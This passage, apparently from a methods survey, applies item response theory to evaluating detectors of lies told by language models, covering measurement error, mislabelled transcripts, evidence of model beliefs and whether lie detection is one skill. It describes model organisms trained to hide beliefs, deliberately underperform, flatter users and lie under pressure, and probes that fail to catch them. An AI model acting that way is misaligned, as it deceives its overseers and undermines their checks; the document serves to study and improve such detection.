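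Tests usually provide little information about the most able test-takers. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the approximate standard error of an ability as 1 divided by the square root of the summed item information. In the two-parameter model, each item contributes a²P(1 − P), which is close to zero when P is close to 1. On all five capability benchmarks examined in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), information peaked below the level of the top tenth of models. Items that almost no one gets right also provide little information. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them. If no detector catches a lie, the lie's difficulty is somewhere above the best detector's ability, and the exact estimate depends on the prior.

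Spagliardi and colleagues give no error bars for the skills from 1.19 to 6.06. Their formula for the standard error adds the prior's information to that of the items:

SE = 1/√(1 + Σ a²P(1 − P))

The result can never exceed 1, even for a model that has answered no items. It is 0.47 for the perfect model in the invented test, which suggests a skill between about 2.7 and 4.5. However, the answers alone are compatible with any skill above 3.6.

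A paper that claims to separate lie detectors near the ceiling should therefore report how many lies each one missed and how much its estimated skill changes under a wider prior. The intervals for these skills should include the uncertainty in the item parameters and be allowed to be asymmetric, since the data limit such a skill far better from below than from above. Resampling whole detectors and refitting shows how much the item estimates depend on the particular group of detectors, and resampling whole items shows how much the skill estimates depend on the particular items. Takayama and Shimizu tested both kinds of resampling in simulations and found that the resulting errors closely matched the true variation, though they warn that related test takers break the assumption of independence.

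### Explaining difficulty by the kind of lie

Difficulties become more useful when the model connects them to features of the transcripts. Instead of estimating every *b* in isolation, the analyst can write it as

b = γ₀ + γ₁ · trained + γ₂ · no chain of thought + ε

where each feature is 1 if it applies and 0 if it does not, and ε is what the features leave unexplained. Psychometricians call this an explanatory item response model. Suppose γ₀ = −0.6, γ₁ = 1.3 and γ₂ = 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.8 for ε (all invented). A trained lie without a chain of thought then has a predicted difficulty of 1.4, and a detector with θ = 1 would have a 40% chance of catching a lie of exactly that difficulty. For lies one standard deviation easier or harder, the chance would be 60% or 23%.

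Such a model helps when there are few detectors, because all the lies of one kind contribute to the same coefficient. It also improves the difficulty estimates for individual lies. If four detectors' answers give a lie an estimated difficulty of 2.0 with a standard error of 1.0, and the model predicts 1.4 from the lie's features with a standard deviation of 0.8, weighting each value by its precision gives 1.63 with a standard error of 0.62.

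Zhao and colleagues ran a related analysis in two steps, first estimating the item parameters and then testing how they varied with features of the texts. They used Wilks' Λ, which is near 0 when groups differ strongly and near 1 when they hardly differ. It was 0.37 for whether a person or a machine wrote the text, 0.89 for the type of text and 0.97 for length. With 32,000 texts, every effect was statistically significant, so they sensibly focused more on effect sizes. The strong effect of authorship may partly reflect how readily the detectors flag texts, for the same reason that thresholds can make lies look harder than honest transcripts. Analyzing only lies at one false-positive rate would avoid much of that problem. Treating the estimated difficulties as data also ignores their uncertainty, which a one-step fit would carry through to the coefficients.

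The coefficients describe causes only if the features vary independently. Cooney and colleagues' prompted and trained lies also differ in topic, form of question and subject model, so a coefficient for "trained" fitted to these data would mix these effects. Their prompted version of the gender-concealment lie helps separate them because it keeps the topic and changes the source of the lie. A full design would pair every hidden behaviour with an instructed version on the same subject model.

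The number of transcripts also overstates how much we can learn from such a study about trained lies in general. Cooney and colleagues' model organisms have seven hidden behaviours, so even thousands of their transcripts sample only seven behaviours. The analyst should add a term for each behaviour to the item response model and expect a wide interval for the difficulty of an eighth.

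## Telling hard lies from wrong labels

Item response models treat every label as correct. If most detectors miss a transcript labelled as a lie, the fitted model gives it a high difficulty, and an analyst may mistake a mislabelled honest answer for a subtle lie. The pattern of answers across detectors helps to distinguish the two, but the analyst often also needs evidence about what the subject model believed.

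### Wrong labels in the fitted model

Reversing a label turns every right answer into a wrong one, so a detector's chance of a correct answer changes from P to 1 − P. In the two-parameter model, this has the same effect as reversing the sign of the discrimination:

1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(a(θ − b)))

The curve then falls as skill rises, because better detectors are more likely to contradict a wrong label.

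The next table gives the chance of a correct answer on three invented items, all labelled as lies. The hard lie has *b* = 2 and *a* = 1. The mislabelled item is an honest transcript that would be easy if its label were right (*b* = −2, *a* = 1). The item with no signal contains nothing any detector can use.

| Detector's skill | Hard lie | Mislabelled item | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
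| −1 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| **Average** | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The hard lie and the mislabelled item have the same average, so only the pattern of results across detectors can separate them. Suppose five detectors, one at each skill level, judge an item. If only the strongest gets it right, that result is about 55 times as probable for the hard lie as for the mislabelled item. If only the weakest gets it right, the ratio reverses. If all five get it wrong, the result is equally probable for both items.

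Programs that require positive discrimination hide this pattern because they fit a falling curve as nearly flat. An audit for wrong labels should therefore allow negative discrimination values.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for falling curves in seven ordinary AI benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 items. They added an upper limit *d* to the model:

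P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here *d* is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model agrees with the label. They fitted each item once with *d* = 1, which makes the curve rise towards certainty, and once with *d* = 0, which makes it fall towards zero. They treated an item as suspect if *d* = 0 fitted better, which it did for 874 items. Of the 200 most suspect items, excluding those where either answer was defensible, 95% had wrong labels. Ranking items by low discrimination instead was slightly less precise on the first 100 (95%, against 98%) and much less precise on the first 200 (72.5%).

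These percentages depend on GPT-5.4's judgment of whether each label was wrong, and GPT-5.4 may share mistakes with the other strong models whose disagreement made the items suspect. The method is also less precise with fewer models. Among the 100 most suspect items, the share with wrong labels fell from 98% with all 114 models to 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. Lie-detection studies usually have about as few detectors as these smaller groups, and their detectors may cover a narrower range of skill.

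A correctly labelled item can also have a falling curve. The search flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and checked. Weaker models seemed to guess on these six, while stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong option. Land and Bikel therefore describe the list of flagged items as "a review queue and not a relabeling".

Something similar could happen with lies. Several probes rank false denials of hazardous knowledge backwards, so a group of mostly such probes could give that whole dataset negative discriminations. A single falling curve among similar items whose curves rise is therefore better evidence of a wrong label than a whole dataset of falling curves. Response bias could also make curves fall when the labels are correct. If most items are lies, detectors that readily flag transcripts as deceptive get most items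 right and look skilled, but they fail on honest transcripts, so the curves for those transcripts may fall.

### Detectors with improbable errors

Person-fit statistics apply the same idea to test takers. They measure how unlikely someone's pattern of right and wrong answers is, given that person's estimated ability. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) lists detecting exam fraud and careless survey answers among their uses.

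One such statistic, outfit, starts from the gap between each answer (1 or 0) and its predicted probability. *TopicResponse* (2016) explains that it divides each gap by its standard deviation, squares the results and averages them. The expected value is about 1, and lucky guesses and careless mistakes push it up. Another common statistic, *l*z, uses the log-likelihood *l* of the whole row of answers:

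lz = (l − E(l)) / SD(l)

E(*l*) and SD(*l*) are the mean and standard deviation of *l* expected for a test taker with the estimated skill. A strongly negative value means the row is improbable.

In the next example, three invented detectors judge six lies with difficulties of −2, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2. Each detector gets three right, so the Rasch model gives each a skill of 0.

| Answers, easiest lie to hardest | Outfit | lz |
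|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 0.21 | 1.04 |
| 0 1 1 0 0 1 | 2.63 | −1.74 |
| 0 0 0 1 1 1 | 5.83 | −5.91 |

Analysts often flag values of *l*z below −1.96, a cutoff that assumes the statistic follows a standard normal distribution. *Simplicity Above Elegance*, citing a 2001 result by Snijders, notes that it does not when the skill is estimated from the same answers. A safer check is to simulate many rows from the fitted model, re-estimate the skill for each, and count how often the simulated statistic is at least as low as the observed value.

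Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, applied a related statistic to 71 language models answering medical questions. They found improbable response patterns at every level of accuracy, so a model's total score would not reveal them. One weak model correctly answered 9.6% of easy questions but 13.7% of medium ones. The researchers suggest that such models respond to the surface format of a question.

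Some of the oddities may come from the questions instead. Eight of the 15 best models did no better on "extremely easy" questions than on "easy" ones. In the two-parameter model, an item that 80% of average models pass has a difficulty of −0.7 if its discrimination *a* is 2, but −2.8 if *a* is 0.5. A model with ability θ = 2 would pass the first item 99.5% of the time and the second only 92% of the time, even though the second has the lower difficulty. A strong model can therefore seem to do worse than expected on the easiest questions because those questions discriminate poorly.

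A lie detector might fail easy items and pass hard ones because it reacts to a cue that is missing from the easy lies, because its training data included some of the test items, or because somebody ran it with the wrong settings on one dataset. It might also be right about items with wrong labels, or agree with wrong labels that other detectors reject. Land and Bikel found a reward model (a model that scores other models' responses) that agreed with 78% of the suspect labels on preference tests, compared with 38% for similar models. They think its training data may have included the benchmark data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. A lie detector trained on labels from the same pipeline as the test labels could also score well by agreeing with wrong labels.

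Analysts of exam data often remove test takers with improbable patterns of answers or give them less weight, according to *Robust Estimation of Item Parameters via Divergence Measures in Item Response Theory* (2025). This is riskier with a dozen lie detectors, because removing one can change every item's estimated difficulty, and the detector with the unusual pattern may be the only one that catches a certain kind of lie.

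### What wrong labels do to a good detector

If 5% of the labels in each class are wrong, a perfect detector disagrees with 50 labels in every 1,000. Its measured accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUROC are all 95%. A detector that scores 97% accuracy on the same set must have agreed with at least 20 of those 50 wrong labels.

Wrong labels do far more damage at a low false-positive rate. Five percent of the transcripts labelled honest are really lies, and a perfect detector flags all of them. To lower the measured false-positive rate to 1%, the analyst has to raise the threshold until the detector flags only a fifth of those lies. If lies have the same distribution of scores whatever their labels, the detector then also catches only a fifth of the correctly labelled lies. These make up 95% of the transcripts labelled as lies, so the measured catch rate is 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. Setting the threshold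 on separate transcripts that are certainly honest avoids this problem.

In some real datasets, far more than 5% of the labels may be wrong. Cooney and colleagues checked the part of Liars' Bench that uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics. An answer counts as a lie if the model picks the right option under ordinary prompts but a wrong one when the user says that the right answer would help build a bioweapon. They asked a model without the usual safety refusals whether it agreed with the official answers. It disagreed in 34% of the Llama 3.3 70B transcripts labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest.

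If every disputed label were wrong, a perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of only about 0.77 on this set. The true loss is probably smaller, because the checker makes mistakes and an error in the official answers doesn't always make a lie label wrong. A model that believes the official answer and gives a different one under pressure is still lying by the minimal definition, even if its new answer is true. Cooney and colleagues say they are unsure how much these errors affect published results.

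### Labels as claims about beliefs and goals

Some labels would remain uncertain even if every answer key were correct. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers still lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which the paper defines as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. Such a label is a claim about a model's beliefs and goals, which a transcript doesn't show directly.

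Some deceptive behaviour is only a reflex. A stick insect fools predators without deciding to. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea what its owner believes. One way to test this is to see whether the dog gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained a language model to give wrong answers to users named Alice, and Smith and colleagues think it was probably carrying out a trained response rather than trying to make Alice believe anything. A poker player's bluff is different because it depends on how the player expects the opponent to react.

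It can also be unclear whether a model is lying or role-playing. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, which MASK would count as dishonest, but it also narrated its own posture and eye contact, as if writing fiction. When asked who would write such prompts, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. The question itself may have drawn attention to how artificial the prompts were, so this answer does not prove that Gemini suspected this while playing the part.

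Prompts may also change what a model believes. After a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. The MASK personas, by contrast, almost always ended when the model was told it could stop role-playing. The instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same lasting effect, so Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini was merely obeying its instructions. If Gemini believed it was Qwen, it was being honest when it said so.

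Most lie-detection datasets use the minimal definition, which does not mention goals, so a reflexive or role-played falsehood can still count as a lie if the model believes otherwise. This answers part of the objection, but not the part about belief, which is equally hard to establish under either definition. A set of transcripts may be adequate for testing detectors of known falsehoods but still be poor evidence about strategic deception, so it needs to be clear which of the two the labels refer to.

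### Evidence of belief

Researchers usually check a model's belief by asking the same question neutrally, but this can mislabel chance errors as lies. If a model gives the right answer 80% of the time under any prompt, it will be right when asked neutrally and wrong under pressure in 16% of cases without lying in any of them. Requiring five right answers to the neutral question reduces this to 7%. Researchers can estimate how often these errors occur by asking the neutral question again instead of the pressured one and counting the contradictions. However, repeating the neutral question cannot rule out that the pressured prompt changed the model's belief.

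The chain of thought gives evidence from the moment of the lie. Smith and colleagues accept that a plain statement of intent to deceive is usually enough to label a response deceptive. But they object that a model may deceive without writing down its intent, and labels based on written reasoning would then count that deception as honest. Cooney and colleagues, who kept only lies where the reasoning contained a clear sign of the hidden belief, add that training on written reasoning can teach a model to state a belief it does not hold.

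They therefore tested whether the beliefs of some of their model organisms carried over to new tasks. One task was to translate "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective's form depends on the speaker's gender. A model that secretly believes its user is a woman should write "contente". The organisms built on the newer Qwen model used the intended gender in 78% of such cases, and those built on the older one did so in 60%. An earlier organism from Liars' Bench, trained to believe that its user is a man, did so in 49%. The organisms trained to do badly at maths in English reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

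A model can score below 100% and still hold the belief, because it can often answer acceptably without using it. Transfer to a new task makes a memorised reply less likely, but it shows that the model holds the belief during that task, not necessarily that it held the belief when it lied.

A confession is limited evidence that a model has a hidden behaviour, because models sometimes confess to behaviours they were never trained to have. When Cooney and colleagues questioned Llama 3.3 70B, which had no such training, it confessed to each of four hidden behaviours in 17.5% to 20% of its answers. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%.

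### Labels for 200,000 examples

Hopkins and colleagues carried out the largest of these labelling efforts, collecting about 200,000 examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. The settings included false statements of fact, deliberate underperformance, flattery and misleading accounts of the model's own reasoning. They recorded the model's answer to a neutral question, asked again under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. GPT-5 then reviewed these possible lies with full information about how they had arisen.

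The review changed about 25% of the labels overall and 46% in "self-sycophancy", which tests whether a model judges a message differently when it is presented as the model's own. Many of the original labels in the flattery settings were probably due to chance. Hinting at the user's opinion sometimes moved an answer towards that opinion and sometimes away from it, but the first labelling method counted every move towards it as a lie.

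GPT-5's label changes are not always corrections. One human annotator checked its judgements on at most ten examples in each of seven categories. The annotator agreed with GPT-5 on eight of ten factual lies, which is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. The published check does not include self-sycophancy, where the labels were least stable.

Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, training on half of the lie types and testing on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones, and longer training did not close the gap. A detector trained on false claims that a model couldn't read ASCII art also worked on deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Similar wording predicted how well detection transferred between lie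 types better than the researchers' categories did.

Wrong labels are one possible reason. In one setting, a star marked the right answer in earlier examples, then a wrong answer in a later question. Models often chose the starred answer and justified it without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a model may have no access to why it chose an answer, in which case its explanation is sincere. They add that some flattery may be reflexive and that playing a role may change a model's beliefs. In all three cases, a detector trained on the labels could succeed by recognising the setting without detecting any lie.

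With prompting alone, Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. A perfect detector could score that high only if no more than 1% to 2% of the labels were wrong in ways unrelated to its judgements. But Hopkins and colleagues write that they find it hard to trust even their best labels. If more than 1% to 2% are wrong, Qwen must make many of the same labelling mistakes as GPT-5. This is plausible, since both are language models judging the same conversations. The score would then partly measure agreement between the two models.

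### Reviewing suspect items

Reviewers can use the fitted model to select which items to read, but should never use it to decide the labels. They should read the items with falling curves, the items that every detector misses and a random sample of the rest. The random sample matters because most items are not suspect, so even a low error rate among them can mean many wrong labels. In the study by Land and Bikel, 81% of suspect items and 3% of the others had wrong or debatable labels, which comes to about 710 suspect items and 550 others.

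The readers should see the whole transcript, the system prompt, the answers to neutral questions and any chain of thought, but not the current label or the detectors' outputs. Knowing that every strong detector classified a transcript as honest is likely to sway a reader, and changing labels to match the detectors raises the detectors' scores even if the changes are wrong. Two readers can work separately and choose between "lie", "honest" and "unclear". If both choose the same label and it differs from the current one, the analyst changes it. The analyst puts unclear items in a separate group and reports results with and without them.

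The fact that all detectors miss an item is not enough reason to delete it. Suppose a set has 1,000 lies and every detector misses the same 60. If one detector catches 900 lies, deleting those 60 would raise its score from 90% to 95.7%, although the detector has not improved. It could also remove the lies for which a better detector is most needed. Land and Bikel could not use such items in their fit, but they read all 27 questions on which every ordinary model disagreed with the label.

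Automatic screening can seem more effective than it is. Before fitting their models, Luo and colleagues removed every question that ran against the general pattern or followed it only weakly, which left 645 of 1,100. Their accuracy in predicting unseen answers rose from 81.2% to 83.3%, but some of that gain may have come from removing questions whose answers were hard to predict.

### Lies that no method reveals

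To label a statement a lie, researchers have to show that the model believed something else, and Cooney and colleagues point out that showing this is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore label only the lies that some method exposes in at least one setting. If a lie leaves no trace in the model's reasoning, its answers to other questions or its behaviour elsewhere, even careful reviewers cannot tell it from an honest mistake, so they label it honest or leave it unlabelled.

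The hardest lies are therefore missing from every difficulty scale, which can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose 60 of 100 lies leave a trace in the chain of thought, and a judge catches 90% of those but only 20% of the other 40. It catches 62% overall. If researchers can label only the 60 with a trace, its measured catch rate is 90%. An item response model cannot correct this, because it estimates difficulty from judges' answers and has none for lies outside the labeled set.

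Labeling lies with evidence that the detectors can't use reduces this problem. For example, an experimenter can put a plausible fact in a model's system prompt and hide that prompt from the judge. The label then doesn't depend on the model revealing what it knows, although the model may still not believe the fact.

Smith and colleagues suggest avoiding individual labels by having equally capable models play games that reward lying. If access to a lie detector raises one player's win rate above 50%, the detector is useful, even if nobody can tell which statements were lies. But this method produces no labelled items, so it cannot add the missing lies to the scale.

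## Testing whether lie detection is one skill

A skill estimate needs more than correct labels to be meaningful. A model with a single θ assumes that detectors good at one kind of lie are good at the others. If some detectors are better at spotting false denials and others at spotting invented facts, θ averages their skill over whatever mix of lies the set contains, and it changes when the mix does. An analyst can test the assumption by correlating skills across kinds of lie, looking for clusters among the items, and checking whether a model with several skills predicts new answers better than a model with one.

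### Correlating skills across kinds of lie

The simplest test is to estimate each detector's skill separately on each kind of lie and correlate the estimates across detectors. A correlation near 1 supports a single scale. A low one may only reflect noise, because the expected correlation is

r(observed) = r(true) × √(ρ₁ρ₂)

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of estimates, meaning the share of their variance that comes from real differences between detectors. If both reliabilities are 0.6, two perfectly correlated skills will show a correlation of only 0.6.

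The correlation between tasks also depends on which detectors are included. EleutherAI published AUROCs for six baseline methods and two of its own on the Iris and Notus validation sets. The correlation between a method's average on Iris and its average on Notus is 0.70 across all eight methods, but 0.15 across the six baselines. Neither figure is strong evidence about whether the two sets require the same skill. The baselines all scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on Notus, so they varied too little there for the correlation to be informative. EleutherAI developed its own two methods with feedback from both sets, which could make them good at both even if the sets require different skills.

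Small samples are a further problem. With 14 detectors, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.81.

### Eigenvalues of the item correlations

The second test can be run without first sorting the lies into kinds. The analyst correlates every pair of items across detectors and computes the eigenvalues of the resulting correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the items' total variance is explained by one pattern of differences between detectors, and the eigenvalues sum to the number of items. One large eigenvalue followed by small ones suggests a single skill.

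In an invented example, a test has ten items, five denials and five fabrications, and items of the same kind correlate at 0.5. If items of different kinds also correlate at 0.5, the first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 5.5 and the other nine are 0.5 each. If items of different kinds correlate at 0.1, the first two eigenvalues are 3.5 and 2.5, and the other eight are 0.5 each.

Scoring answers as right or wrong can produce a second large eigenvalue even when there is only one skill. Suppose 90% of detectors catch an easy lie and 10% catch a hard one. Even if every detector that catches the hard lie also catches the easy one, scores on the two lies correlate at only 0.11. Items then cluster by difficulty. Psychometricians avoid this by using tetrachoric correlations, which estimate how strongly two continuous traits behind the answers are related. Differences in threshold can have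 a similar effect, which is another reason to analyse only lies, at a single false-positive rate.

Analysts often count the eigenvalues above 1, but this rule fails when there are few detectors. With 14 detectors and 1,000 items, at most 13 eigenvalues can differ from zero, so those 13 average about 77 even if the answers are random. Simulated data provide a better comparison. The analyst fits the one-skill model, generates many response matrices of the same size from it, and checks whether the real second eigenvalue is larger than nearly all the simulated second eigenvalues.

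### A model with several skills

The third test fits a model in which each detector has more than one skill. With two skills, the usual formula is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − k)))

where a₁ and a₂ are how strongly the item depends on each skill, and k is how hard it is overall. A high value of one skill can make up for a low value of the other if the item depends on both.

In the next table, two invented detectors judge equal numbers of denials and fabrications. Denials depend only on the first skill (a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0), and fabrications depend only on the second (a₁ = 0, a₂ = 1). Every item has k = 0.

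| Detector | θ₁ | θ₂ | Denials caught | Fabrications caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 0 | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| S | 0 | 2 | 50% | 88% | 69% |

A one-skill model gives both detectors θ = 0.80 and predicts that each will catch 69% of either kind of lie. On new answers from these detectors, the average logarithmic penalty would be 0.62 for the one-skill model and 0.53 for the two-skill model. The analyst should hide scattered answers for this comparison, because hiding all of a detector's answers on fabrications would leave no data for estimating its second skill.

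The fit alone doesn't determine what the skills are, because rotating the two axes changes every θ and every *a* but leaves the predictions the same. One solution is to let each item depend only on the skill for its own kind of lie. This adds one number per detector to a two-parameter model, so it is more practical with few detectors than the five-dimensional model that Zhao and colleagues fitted to detectors of AI-written text. The models compared should include one with a single dimension. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three factors in safety benchmarks, but their test takers were the models themselves.

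### Probes for sixteen kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues come closest to testing whether lie detection involves separate skills. They trained probes on factual statements using the Apollo recipe, with Gemma 2 9B as the subject model, and varied the honest and dishonest system prompts. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that a probe would have to detect the effect of the prompt rather than whether the statement was true. The default prompts asked the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. Other prompt pairs targeted 16 kinds of deception from a 1991 taxonomy, such as evasion, bluffing, forgery and white lies.

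They tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own replies. The default probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the model tries to convince the user of something false, and 0.374 on a set in which the model is pressured to misstate known facts. The best single probe, chosen on 150 separate transcripts from three of the datasets, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best targeted probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797.

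That last figure overestimates what an organisation could achieve, because the highest score on each dataset partly reflects luck. The smallest dataset has 27 lies and 27 honest replies, so the AUROC of a probe with no information would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.08. The best of 16 independent probes like this would score about 0.64 on average. The bias is smaller on larger datasets and for probes that make similar errors, but it always pushes the average up. The dataset with pressure to misstate known facts, where the best probe reached 0.697, alone accounts for 30% of the total gain over the default probe.

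But luck does not explain everything. Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half at random, chose the best targeted probe on one half and ranked the probes again on the other. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% expected by chance. Agreement between the two rankings averaged 0.69, but ranged from 0.99 on instructed lies to 0.20 on a dataset where the model doubles down on a lie. In a separate test on 16 synthetic datasets, one for each kind of deception, the matching probe was among the top three in eight cases, compared with about three expected if all 16 probes were equally good.

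Their best-known result is weaker evidence for separate skills. They trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, training facts, layers and choices of tokens. The prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7% and the training facts 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt explained 71.0%. But a single skill could produce the same result if some prompts make better probes for every kind of lie. If the skills were separate, the best prompt would change with the kind of lie, but the analysis could not test this because it did not include the dataset as a factor.

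The researchers also correlated the probes' scores across transcripts and found five clusters. Six of the targeted probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, correlated at 0.84 or more, so the 16 prompts don't give 16 independent detectors. But the clusters aren't necessarily skills, because two probes can give similar scores by reacting to fiction or to a topic, whether or not their verdicts are right. To test whether probes share a skill, one has to correlate the correctness of their verdicts.

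Different probes may also detect the same signal of lying but respond to different unrelated features as well. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and truthfully answers a question about known software problems in the 737 MAX. The default probe flags this answer as deceptive, but the probe trained on overt lies does not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the default probe may flag the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If so, the two probes could disagree because one of them also responds to stepping out of a role, even if both detect the same signal of lying. Natarajan and colleagues concede that the targeted probes partly capture a shared signal of deceptive intent.

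### Transfer to new kinds of lie

Two papers from November 2026 measured how well probes trained on one kind of lie work on others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, probes trained on instructed lies had an average AUROC of 0.99 on new examples of that kind and 0.67 on other kinds. On Llama 3.3 70B, AUROC fell by 0.18 for false claims about the model itself, where the system prompt can also instruct the model to lie, and by 0.49, to chance, for wrong answers to hazardous questions.

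More training data made transfer to other kinds of lie slightly worse. When the probes had access to hidden layers, their scores on these lies held steady up to about 560 training transcripts and then fell, while their scores on instructed lies kept rising. The extra transcripts probably taught the probes details specific to instructed lies.

Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on each of six datasets and tested it on the other five. The average AUROC was 0.983 on the training dataset and 0.732 on the other five, and 6 of the 30 training and test pairings scored below chance. Training on five datasets together and testing on the sixth raised the average to 0.850. More varied training data therefore helped the probe detect kinds of lie that were not in its training data, as one would expect if the kinds share a signal. However, when Moustafa and colleagues compared training on fabrications,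 omissions, exaggerations and a mixture of all three, the mixture did not do best on any of their four test sets. Hopkins and colleagues' fine-tuned detectors also failed to transfer well.

The strongest hint of two separate signals in the November papers comes from a detector that Al Zami and colleagues based on whether Llama can answer a question. They gave Llama 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, added the same denial of knowledge after each one, and took the difference between the two sets' average activations. The next table compares this "knowledge direction" with the role-play direction, which was built from honest and deceptive characters.

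| Lies | Role-play direction | Knowledge direction |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself | 0.912 | 0.641 |
| Insider trading | 0.980 | 0.881 |
| Lies on instruction | 0.978 | 0.906 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.712 | 0.830 |
| Denials of hazardous knowledge | 0.912 | 0.865 |
| Denials with identical wording | 0.721 | 0.793 |

In the last row, every reply reads "I do not know the answer." The best random direction scored 0.733 on these replies. The knowledge direction beat that score, but the role-play direction did not. This is weak evidence that the two directions are detectors with different strengths. An ordinary probe from the same layer scored 0.779 on the same replies, which is not statistically distinguishable from the knowledge direction's score. The lies and honest denials also answer different questions, so the knowledge direction may partly be detecting the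 topic. It also beat random directions on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies.

### One signal or several

Poor transfer between datasets could have two explanations. Models may represent lying in one general way, but probes trained on a narrow dataset learn the dataset's quirks along with it. Or models may represent a false denial differently from a flattering lie, so no single probe can detect both well.

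In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) provide evidence for the first reading. Their probe, trained on role-play lies by Llama 3.1 8B, had an AUROC of 0.706 on false reports about insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. They then reduced the activations to 100 principal components, the combinations that vary most in the role-play data, and searched for a small subset that worked well on the new lies. The weights still came only from the role-play data, but the scores rose to 0.929 and 0.832. A probe trained directly on deliberate underperformance reached 0.869.

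The role-play data evidently contained a usable signal that the original probe had missed. But the search used labels from the new lies, so the improved scores are an upper limit on what is possible without them. When a language model instead chose the components without those labels, using descriptions of what they seemed to encode, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662. The search selected only five components for more than one of the three test sets, so it may have found partly different signals for different lies.

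Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both readings are partly right. Their probes transferred well between five kinds of true and false statement but scored only about 0.55 on lies in which Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them. The researchers then removed the directions that several kinds shared and trained new probes on what was left. Each new probe was still accurate on the kind it was trained on but close to chance on the others. This suggests that general and specific signals both exist.

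Success on all kinds of lie after joint training does not prove that there is one general signal, because a linear probe can add several specific signals together and work on every kind it was trained on. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility. A fairer test leaves one kind of lie out of training, as Al Zami and colleagues did.

Probes can transfer well for reasons unrelated to deception. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject had a perfect AUROC on lies about others, but all the lies used the same prompt template, which the probes may have learned to recognise. Transfer can also be stronger one way than the other. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) found that a probe trained on spontaneous lies, which Llama 3.1 70B told without being instructed to, reached 0.999 on instructed lies, while the best probe trained on instructed lies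 reached 0.918 on spontaneous ones. The directions for the two kinds of lie had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that can find them also finds the more obvious traces of instructed lies. If so, the two kinds would differ more in how hard they are to detect than in the skill needed to detect them.

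Telling the readings apart requires at least two independently written datasets for each kind of lie. With only one, a skill at catching denials looks the same as a skill at handling that dataset's wording. After correcting for noise, the correlations between detectors' skills would point to one of three explanations:

| Same kind of lie, different datasets | Different kinds of lie | Likely explanation |
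|---|---|---|
| High | High | One general skill |
| High | Low | A separate skill for each kind of lie |
| Low | Low | Skills tied to individual datasets |

The detectors should include judges and follow-up classifiers as well as probes. Natarajan and colleagues' targeted probes all read the same layer of one model, so their results cannot show whether judges have different strengths from probes. Another useful experiment would add one kind of lie at a time to a probe's training data and test the probe on a kind left out. If there is a general signal, performance on the left-out kind should keep improving as more kinds are added.

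The Aletheia's Quest contest may offer the best existing data. According to Al Zami and colleagues, its organisers published results for 30 entries on ten held-out datasets. With 30 entries, a correlation of 0.5 between scores on two datasets would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.73, and entries that share a judge would make the uncertainty larger. The data are enough to detect a large departure from a single skill, but probably not to determine how many skills there are.

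### Reporting a profile or a weighted score

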